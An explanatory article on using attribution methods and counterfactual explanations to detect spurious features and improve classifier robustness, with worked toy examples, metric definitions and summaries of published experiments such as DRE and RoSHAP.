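# Using attribution and counterfactual explanations to make models more robust

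## Robustness, attributions and counterfactuals: the basic concepts

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph, or "accept" or "refuse" for a loan application. Its robustness is how well it keeps working when inputs no longer resemble the examples it learned from. Attributions and counterfactuals began as ways of explaining single predictions to people, and researchers have also tried using them to improve robustness. An attribution gives each input feature, or each feature inside the model, a score for how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual is the closest changed version of an input that receives a different output from the model.

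### Why classifiers rely on spurious features

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Developers then usually test the model on further examples from the same source. When several rules fit both sets, nothing in this procedure favours the rule the developers had in mind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated the point with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network classified new images with the same layout easily, and dropped to random guessing once the shapes appeared in other places. Shape would have worked as a rule, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had settled on location. (A convolutional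 network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut, so architecture matters as well as data.)

Location was a spurious feature because it predicted the label in the training data but not under changed conditions. Shape was a stable feature because its relation to the label holds across the conditions of interest. Some researchers prefer the term "shortcut", which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats as largely synonymous with "spurious". Similar cases occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital from marks such as a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess fairly well using that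 hospital's pneumonia rate.

More data of the same kind rarely fixes this, because grazing cows do stand on grass. The usual training loss also does little to drive further learning once a network has a simple predictor that works. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* points to cases in which networks rely on one feature although another predicts the label better, and notes that we still lack a general understanding of why.

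A classifier with two features is enough to show the mechanism. Let $x_1$ describe the shape of the animal in a picture and $x_2$ the background, with positive values for a cow's shape and for grass, and negative values for a camel's shape and for sand. The classifier computes

$$s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$$

and answers "cow" if $s$ is positive and "camel" if it is negative. The correct label depends on shape alone, but cows stood on grass and camels on sand throughout the training pictures, and the classifier ended up with the larger weight on the background. A cow on grass at $x = (2, 1)$ scores 10. With the background reversed, at $(2, -1)$, the score falls to 2 and the answer is still right. At $(2, -2)$, where the sand is more prominent, the score is $-2$ and the cow becomes a "camel". A test set of cows on grass and camels on sand would show perfect accuracy and give no hint of the problem.

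### Distribution shift, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, as when a classifier trained on photos of cows on grass is given photos of cows on sand. A robust classifier should answer correctly on shifted data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. OOD detection is the separate task of flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. A classifier may also have to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately changed to make the model err. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated size limit.

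Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others. Suppose a repair removes the background from the toy classifier and leaves $s = 3x_1$. The classifier now handles cows on any background. But it also scores the input $(200, 0)$, which is a hundred times more cow-like than the example above, at 600 and answers "cow", with no sign that the input is strange. And if earlier layers compute $x_1$ from pixels, an attacker may be able to push it from 0.1 to $-0.1$ with changes that no viewer would notice. A detector that rejects all cows on sand prevents the mistake at $(2, -2)$, but it leaves the classifier unchanged and discards the correct answer at $(2, -1)$. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training, covers small changes to an input but not a change as large as a move from pasture to desert.

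These points are logical, and how often trained networks meet one demand but not another is an empirical question. The failures can share a cause. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial attacks as tests on the worst possible OOD data for a particular model, and argue that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. They also cite networks that classify an abstract pattern unlike anything in training as a guitar with high certainty. A better rule for telling guitars from violins would not necessarily prevent this error.

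OOD detection needs its own measures because accuracy doesn't measure it. A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) use the two standard measures in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution input, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

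Detectors with nearly equal AUROC can differ a good deal in how many OOD inputs they accept. For example, a detector might give 20 in-distribution inputs the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs the scores 8.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40. A threshold of 19.2 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD inputs at 8.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Pairing every OOD input with every in-distribution one gives 100 pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in which the OOD input has the higher score. This happens in 8 + 18 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 86 pairs, so AUROC is 86%. If the score of 18.5 were 19.5 instead, AUROC would rise only to 87%, while FPR95 would halve to 20%.

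### Attribution methods

An attribution method assigns each input feature $x_i$ a number for its importance to the prediction. What counts as important depends on the method (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*). Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for one class.

The simplest method is the input gradient,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

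which measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes a little. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) obtained it for every pixel of an image with a single backward pass through the network and displayed the result as a saliency map. The gradient also has a geometric meaning. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes it as a vector perpendicular to the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

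The toy classifier's gradient is $(3, 4)$ at every input. Another common attribution, gradient-times-input, multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. At $(2, 1)$ this gives $(6, 4)$, which adds up to the score of 10. Gradient-times-input ranks shape higher because shape contributed more to this score, while the gradient ranks the background higher because a unit change in the background changes the score more. Someone who inspected only gradient-times-input on ordinary cows might conclude that the classifier was sound. But at $(2, -2)$ the attribution is $(6, -8)$, and the background outweighs the shape.

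Gradients have a known blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output plainly depends on $x$. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ (a black image, for instance) and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between them:

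$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

This measures how much of the change in output between baseline and input is due to feature $i$, and the attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the flat example, with the baseline at zero, the method gives $x$ the correct attribution of 1. In practice, it takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input.

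Saliency maps of single pixels tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and the late convolutional layers of an image network carry more information about the class. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on those layers. It averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, uses the averages as weights, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

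$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The map $L^c$ shows which regions of the image raise the score for class $c$. It is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for the VGG networks in the original work.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. With $F$ the set of all features and $f_S$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, the value of feature $i$ is

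$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}} - f_S\big],$$

the average change in output when feature $i$ joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could arrive. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that within a broad class of additive attributions no other choice satisfies three reasonable conditions at once. They take $f_S$ to be the model's expected output given the values of the known features, and they approximate the resulting Shapley values, since exact computation is hard. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's departure from its mean.

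If both means are zero in the toy data, Shapley values at $(2, 1)$ are again $(6, 4)$, and so are integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. This agreement depends on the means. If the training pictures averaged 1 on the background feature, its Shapley value at $(2, 1)$ would be 0, even though its weight would still be 4. The two methods can also disagree on nonlinear models. Sundararajan and colleagues show this for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. At the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while a Shapley method splits it evenly. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

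Attributions are also hard to check against the facts. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not devise an experiment that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the input. Selvaraju and colleagues did attempt a check, by covering patches of 2,510 images and recording how much the class score changed. Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with these changes, compared with 0.220 for the best of the older methods tested. Although higher, this is still a weak correlation for a method that is supposed to show what the network used.

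### Counterfactuals and their resemblance to adversarial examples

Stoica and colleagues give the usual formal definition. The counterfactual of an input $x$ is the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; dist(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x),$$

where $f$ now stands for the predicted class and $dist$ is a measure of distance such as the Euclidean one. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, offers the standard example of a refused loan: with €5,000 more in yearly salary and one outstanding loan fewer, the bank's system would have accepted the application. The applicant learns what to change, or what to contest.

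An attacker faces the same minimisation problem. In Freiesleben's version, an applicant obtains the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, a detail she will probably never have to prove. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) concludes from the shared mathematics that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) makes the resemblance precise for models that are approximately linear around the input. For these models, a popular counterfactual method and the DeepFool attack both shift the input along the gradient, and for certain settings they return the same point. The work concerns tabular data, such as lending and criminal-justice records, not images.

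Most authors distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by their purpose. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) observes that researchers working on adversarial images look for changes nobody will notice, and rarely consider whether the altered input looks like real data or whether a person could act on the change. A counterfactual should be both noticeable and plausible. *CF-OPT* (2024) describes plausibility and closeness as arguably the two most important properties of a counterfactual, but reports that the literature has not converged on a definition of plausibility. Plausibility also does not cleanly separate counterfactuals from attacks, because some attacks use a generative model to stay close to realistic data. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that one of these attacks has the same objective as a counterfactual method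 built on the same generative model.

Freiesleben therefore uses the true label, rather than anyone's intentions, to distinguish adversarial examples, which must be misclassified, from counterfactuals, which need not be. A perfect classifier would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 altered until it really is a 9. He argues that image counterfactuals are often misclassified because the input space is so large. Training images fill a tiny part of it, so the nearest input with a different predicted class usually lies where the model is extrapolating.

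The toy classifier supports his claim, if one takes its features at face value. Starting from $(2, 1)$, the closest counterfactual lies just beyond $(0.8, -0.6)$. The animal there still has a cow's shape, so the new answer, "camel", is wrong. For the repaired classifier $s = 3x_1$, the closest counterfactual lies just beyond $(0, 1)$, where the shape becomes a camel's and the new answer is right. Counterfactuals are interesting for robustness because whether they are errors depends partly on which features the model relies on.

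### Two hopes

One hope is that attributions, or distances to counterfactuals, look different when a feature is spurious or an input is unfamiliar, and that developers can spot the difference before errors show up in use. Selvaraju and colleagues report an early case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it classified only 82% of test images correctly. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class constant, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps revealed the problem, but the improvement came from the new pictures and would have been the same if the team had collected them for another reason.

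The other hope is that training on explanations changes what a model relies on. Explanation-guided training adds a loss term, or extra training examples, derived from explanations of the model. Ross reasons that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them to match what experts know should bring the behaviour into line as well. This holds for the toy classifier, whose gradient is its weight vector, so a penalty that forces the second entry to zero removes the background from the decision. It is not guaranteed for a deep network, because the gradient at the training inputs can be zero while the output still depends on the feature elsewhere, as in the flat function above. Most experiments on either hope use image classifiers of modest size. A gain in accuracy after explanation-guided training supports the second hope only if a control, such as the same penalty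 with randomly chosen regions, does not produce the same gain.

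## Finding stable features by comparing attributions

A single attribution describes one input to one trained model, so a developer has to compare several to find out whether a feature is stable. Some researchers change the input slightly and keep the model fixed. Others retrain the model on new or resampled data, or compare data sources such as hospitals or camera locations. Researchers use the terms "stability" or "robustness" for all of these comparisons, but an attribution can pass one test and fail another.

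### Measuring agreement

Suppose a lender retrains its model, and the old and new versions give these attributions for the same applicant:

| Feature | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Debt | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Credit history | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features, by magnitude, that two attributions have in common. The top three are income, debt and credit history for the old model, and debt, income and savings for the new one, so the overlap is 2/3. The overlap misses a serious disagreement, since debt counts against the applicant in the old model and in her favour in the new one.

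*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) uses three measures that take signs into account. Sign agreement is the share of top-k features that appear in both lists with the same sign, which is 1/3 for the applicant above. Consistent direction of contribution is 1 for an input if every feature in either list has the same sign in both models, and 0 otherwise. Signed-set agreement is 1 only if both lists contain the same features with the same signs. The applicant scores 0 on these last two, stricter measures.

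Rank correlation takes all the features into account. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For the lender, ranking by magnitude gives 0.6, while ranking by signed value gives −0.3. A reported correlation therefore means little unless one knows how the features were ranked. With thousands of features it can also depend mostly on the order of features that hardly matter, which is one reason to prefer top-k measures.

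### Small changes to one input

The simplest test is to add a little noise to an input, too little to change the prediction, and recompute the attribution. If the new attribution differs greatly from the original, the attribution depends on details that don't affect the prediction. That makes it poor evidence of which features the model uses, even for that one input.

Some attribution methods are unstable even without added noise. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows that LIME, which randomly removes parts of an input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, can give different attribution maps in two runs on the same image. The paper also shows an attack in which imperceptible noise leaves the prediction unchanged but produces an attribution map unrelated to that prediction.

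Their remedy, MeTFA, applies a statistical test to each feature. It computes attributions for $N$ noisy copies of the input and counts how many of the feature's scores exceed a chosen threshold. If the feature's median score were no higher than the threshold, each score would have at most a 50% chance of exceeding it. With ten copies, the probability of nine or more scores exceeding it would be at most 11/1024, about 1.1%, so a count of nine is good evidence that the feature matters. Because the test concerns the median, a few extreme attributions have little influence on it. Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA makes explanations considerably more stable and only slightly affects how faithfully they describe the model on the original input.

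How much an attribution can change also depends on the model and the data. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove bounds for methods that score features by removing them, including LIME and Shapley values. Let $L$ be the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its output can change with its input. If the method replaces removed features with fixed values, or with values drawn at random from the data, predictions from the remaining features also change at a rate of at most $L$. If it draws values that are realistic given the remaining features, the limit rises to $L + 2BM$, where $B$ bounds the size of the output and $M$ measures how quickly the plausible values of the removed features change with the remaining ones. $M$ can be large when one feature is nearly a combination of others, so correlated features can weaken the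 guarantee even for a smooth model.

Soft stability, from Jin and colleagues, concerns the prediction instead of the scores. It starts with the features that an attribution method ranks highest, hides all the others, and records the model's answer. It then restores up to $r$ hidden features at random and checks whether the answer stays the same. If $\alpha$ is a mask with ones for the selected features, and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is the set of masks that add at most $r$ more, the stability rate is

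$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big],$$

where $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with everything outside the mask hidden and $\cong$ means that the predicted class is the same. In one of their examples, the patches chosen by LIME lead a vision transformer to answer "loggerhead sea turtle", and three more patches change the answer to "coral reef".

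Checking every possible mask would take far too long, so Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by sampling. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-\delta$, they need $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples, or 738 when both are 0.05, however large the image. They tested the top quarter of features on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. For the vision models, LIME and SHAP (the Shapley-based method of Lundberg and Lee) had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and every method did better than random selection. On a language model, RoBERTa, the methods differed less clearly. Averaging the model's predictions over copies of the input with up to half the features randomly hidden generally raised the rates and reduced accuracy only slightly.

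The stability rate measures how close the selected features are to being sufficient for the model's answer, but a high rate does not make them stable features. For example, the pneumonia detector that identified hospitals by a metal token might give the same answer no matter which other parts of the scan one restored. The token would then have a stability rate close to 1. Soft stability also tests only the effect of adding features, whereas spurious cues cause trouble when they disappear or change.

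### Retrained models and resampled data

Retraining shows whether an attribution reflects the task or only one trained model. Researchers train a model, train it again after changing the data, and compare the two attributions for the same test inputs. If the models are equally accurate but their most important features differ, the data probably allow several rules that predict about equally well, so one model's ranking shouldn't be taken as a fact about the world.

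Meyer and colleagues analysed how far attributions move when a model with parameters $\theta_1$, trained on dataset $D_1$, is fine-tuned on a shifted dataset $D_2$. They used the input gradient as the attribution. Under some simplifying assumptions, including a loss that is locally quadratic, they bound the change in parameters by

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C.$$

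In this bound, $d$ is the distance between the datasets after matching their points as closely as possible, $L$ is the first model's Lipschitz constant, $C$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. The change in gradients is at most the change in parameters multiplied by a sensitivity factor. For a network with one hidden layer, the bound on this factor grows with the curvature of the activation function. More weight decay and less curvature should therefore both make attributions more stable.

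Experiments with five-layer networks on tabular data support both predictions. In one, Meyer and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, first with data from before 2012 and then from scratch with all years. The average change in gradient was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 at a weight decay of 0.001 and 0.003 at 0.01. With weight decay at 0.001, replacing the ReLU activation with softplus, a smooth approximation to it, reduced the change to 0.102, and a smoother softplus reduced it to 0.076. Part of the effect of weight decay may be trivial, since smaller weights tend to have smaller gradients and hence smaller differences between them. But sign agreement among the top five features, which does not depend on scale, also improved on loan data.

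The choice of attribution method mattered at least as much. The scores below are for the top three of 23 features in the loan data, after retraining with mild random noise added to the training set. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the input, and kernel SHAP approximates Shapley values.

| Attribution method | Sign agreement | Consistent direction | Signed-set agreement |
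|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

After retraining, only 7% of applicants kept the same top three features with the same signs under the plain gradient, compared with 90% under SmoothGrad for networks trained in the same way. Low agreement between attributions after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the models rely on different features, because a noisy attribution method can also cause it.

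Meyer and colleagues wanted explanations to remain useful to people who act on them, such as an applicant who raises her income because the bank told her to. They did not test whether features with lasting attributions predict better after a shift. They advise, among other things, fine-tuning the old model where possible instead of retraining from scratch. That makes sense for the applicant, but it preserves explanations partly by keeping the model close to its old solution, along with any spurious features the old model relied on.

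Retraining a model many times gives a distribution of scores for each feature. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first shows how single runs can mislead, using a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene-expression measurements. Three different splits into training and test data all gave a perfect macro F1 score, a common measure of classification performance, but the three genes with the highest SHAP values differed substantially between splits. A laboratory that used one split to choose genes for expensive follow-up tests would have chosen them partly by chance.

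RoSHAP draws a bootstrap sample of the data (a sample of the same size, with replacement, which contains about 63% of the original cases), fits a model, and computes SHAP values for the cases left out. After many repetitions, each feature $j$ has a distribution of total attributions $U_j$, where each total is the sum of the absolute SHAP values over the cases. The final score is

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

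$P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature contributes nothing, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. Xiang and colleagues call the three components activity, strength and stability. Among features that contribute in every run, one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 20 scores only 20.

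They tested the score on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried information about the label. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12, and the lowest ranked 85th. With ten runs, eight still ranked in the top 12, but the lowest ranked 317th. SHAP values from a single run put five in the top 12 according to the results table (the text says four), and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. LIME put six in the top 12 from a single run.

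The advantage was smaller in real prediction tasks. On a dataset of 6,598 molecular records, models built from the top features performed about equally well whichever method had chosen them, because many features carried similar information.

RoSHAP also works on image patches. Xiang and colleagues refitted a vision transformer 50 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and examined one picture of a ship that most of the models classified correctly. The highest SHAP value was on the water in one run and on the hull in another. Across all 50 runs, the robust score was highest on the ship.

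The ship example is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether RoSHAP rejects spurious features. In the simulation, the 990 uninformative features had no relation to the label, whereas a spurious feature does predict the label in the training data. Bootstrap samples are drawn from those data, so if cows stand on grass in every picture, they stand on grass in every sample, and grass can be active, strong and stable. Resampling exposes features that one model picked up by accident, but a cue present throughout the dataset can easily pass.

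### Comparing data sources

To expose a cue of this kind, a developer needs data in which the cue relates differently to the label. Suppose the toy classifier's cow on grass, with a gradient-times-input of $(6, 4)$, comes from a farm, and its misclassified cow on sand, with $(6, -8)$, comes from a desert. Shape contributes the same amount to "cow" in both places, while the background's contribution changes sign. Comparing signed attributions within a class across sources would correctly identify shape as the stable feature. Plain gradients would not distinguish the two features, because each feature's gradient is the same in both places.

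This procedure suits tabular data because the same column means the same thing in every source. Photographs are harder because the same pixel may show a coyote at one camera and a branch at another, and no picture from one location has an exact counterpart at another. Separately, changes in attributions between training and live data can signal drift.

Differences in attributions between sources can also come from the attribution method. *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2020) lists sensitivity to distribution shifts among the known weaknesses of existing methods. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) measured the problem on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. They restored the pixels of a blurred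 image in the order given by Grad-CAM and recorded how quickly the score of the correct class recovered. For ordinarily trained networks, this measure of faithfulness averaged 0.778 on the training locations and 0.584 on a new one, so attributions were less reliable on new data, where a developer would most want them.

### Training for consistent attributions

Li and colleagues went on to train networks whose attributions stay consistent across sources. Their method, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), needs labels for the sources but no guide masks, the human-drawn maps of relevant regions that some other methods require. It gets around the lack of matching pictures by blending pictures of the same class from two sources:

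1. Take images $x_e$ and $x_{e'}$ of the same class from sources $e$ and $e'$, and compute their attributions $g(x_e)$ and $g(x_{e'})$.
2. Blend the images pixel by pixel into $\tilde{x} = \tau x_e + (1-\tau)x_{e'}$, with a random weight $\tau$ that is usually close to 0 or 1.
3. Blend the two attributions with the same weight.
4. Compute the attribution of the blended image, and penalise its distance from the blended attribution.

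With the usual classification loss $\ell$, the full training loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\, D\big[g(\tilde{x}),\ \tau g(x_e) + (1-\tau)g(x_{e'})\big] + \gamma\big(\lVert g(x_e)\rVert_1 + \lVert g(x_{e'})\rVert_1\big).$$

$D$ measures the distance between two attributions, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalties (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to weight decay). The last term favours attributions with only a few large values. Without it, a network could satisfy the consistency term by spreading credit evenly over the whole image.

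It is not obvious why the consistency term should discourage spurious features. If $g$ is the input gradient, the toy classifier satisfies the term perfectly even with its full weight on the background, because its gradient is the same for both original images and any blend of them. Deep networks are not linear, so the term does constrain them, but it directly rewards attributions that blend smoothly. Any improvement in the choice of features would be indirect, and only experiments can show whether it occurs.

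For the image experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a mid-sized convolutional network, and computed attributions with Grad-CAM. They held out each source in turn for testing and trained on the rest. Their method raised average accuracy on Terra Incognita to 53.0%, from 46.1% with ordinary training. On VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%.

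| Source left out | Ordinary training (%) | DRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita, location 100 | 49.8 | 64.1 |
| Terra Incognita, location 38 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| Terra Incognita, location 43 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| VLCS, Caltech101 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| VLCS, SUN09 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| VLCS, VOC2007 | 74.6 | 80.2 |

The gains are uneven. About half of the total gain on Terra Incognita comes from location 100, and most of the total gain on VLCS comes from one collection. DRE also helped on tabular data. In a task of predicting the urban share of each patch of land, with nine world regions as the sources, it cut the average error in the region left out by 18.5%.

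I have more doubts about the comparison on images than about the direction of the result.

The accuracies for ordinary training come from an earlier benchmark study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, so differences in code or tuning could account for some of the gap. Li and colleagues themselves cite evidence that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, matches or beats many methods designed for distribution shift. A convincing replication would train both versions in the same code with equal tuning effort. The developers of EGAT, a later adversarial training method, re-ran DRE, and their results are discussed below with adversarial attacks.

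The results also give little support to the idea that consistent attributions caused the gain. When Li and colleagues removed parts of the loss, with VOC2007 as the test source, they obtained these results:

| Training loss | Inconsistency of attributions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.000 | 74.6 |
| Consistency term only | 0.909 | 78.1 |
| Sparsity term only | 0.364 | 71.2 |
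| Both terms | 0.773 | 80.2 |

The network with the most consistent attributions had the lowest accuracy. (The main results list an inconsistency of 0.229 for the full method on this same source, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy with 0.773.) Similarly, CGC, a rival explanation-guided method, reduced inconsistency by 61% on Terra Incognita, yet its accuracy of 47.8% was no better than the 47.9% of Mixup, which blends training images without using attributions. The consistency term does seem to improve accuracy, but this may be because computing gradients on blended images smooths the network, rather than because the attributions become more consistent. A control that kept the blended images but shuffled the target attributions would help to separate these explanations.

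### Why a stable attribution can belong to a spurious feature

Comparing sources fails if the cue behaves the same way in all of them. Suppose the developer of the toy classifier has data from a second farm instead of a desert, with a typical cow at $(2, 1.5)$. Gradient-times-input gives $(6, 4)$ on the first farm and $(6, 6)$ on the second. Both features contribute positively on both farms, so the background passes the test, and adding ten more such farms would only make it look more dependable.

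Correlated features cause a different problem, because retraining can shift credit between them. Suppose that shape and background always had the same value in the training pictures, with an average of zero. The classifiers $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and $7x_1$ would give identical scores on every training picture, and retraining could produce either one. At $(2, 2)$ both score 14, but gradient-times-input gives $(6, 8)$ for the first and $(14, 0)$ for the second. Low agreement across retrained models might lead a developer to discard both features, although shape is stable.

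The disagreement disappears if we compute Shapley values by filling in missing features with values that are realistic given the known ones. Either feature then reveals the other, so both classifiers receive $(7, 7)$. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that this method gives two models the same attributions if they agree on all realistic inputs. The attributions are now stable, but they no longer distinguish a classifier that relies mostly on the background from one that doesn't use it at all, even though only the second would recognise a cow in the desert.

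Neither version of the attribution is wrong. The training data contain no information about which feature will keep working, so no method of dividing credit between the features can identify it. A developer needs pictures in which shape and background indicate different labels, either from a new source or made by editing existing ones.

### Discovering cues that nobody suspected

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on the background can test this directly, but a cue that nobody has thought of is harder to detect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the common name for such cues to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and he failed when he could not see their faces.

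Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a cue to someone who does not know what to look for. They planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, so they knew the right answer. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each added to the training images of a single class. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They classed a model as spurious if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

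They then compared attribution maps from the spurious and normal models. One comparison used only images without the cue, as an engineer's test set might. If both models produce similar maps on these images, the engineer gets no warning that one relies on the cue. In another comparison, they checked for false alarms, which are maps that highlight the cue although the model does not rely on it.

When the researchers knew the cue and it was visible, as with the tag or the stripes, attributions on images containing it revealed the model's reliance on it. Attributions worked less well for the blur. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods could conclusively detect this reliance. The attribution methods were also prone to false alarms, which matters for any procedure that discards features based on an attribution map.

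A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave similar results. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. No explanation was effective for participants who had not been warned about spurious cues. For those who had been warned, only concept activation helped, and only with visible cues. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

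*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) challenges this conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations distinguish models that rely on a spurious cue from normal models when the cue is unknown. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image patterns. Both recognised horses very accurately. The researchers computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The deep network's highest scores fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector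 classifier's fell on a small source tag in the lower left corner of certain images. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed the pattern before.

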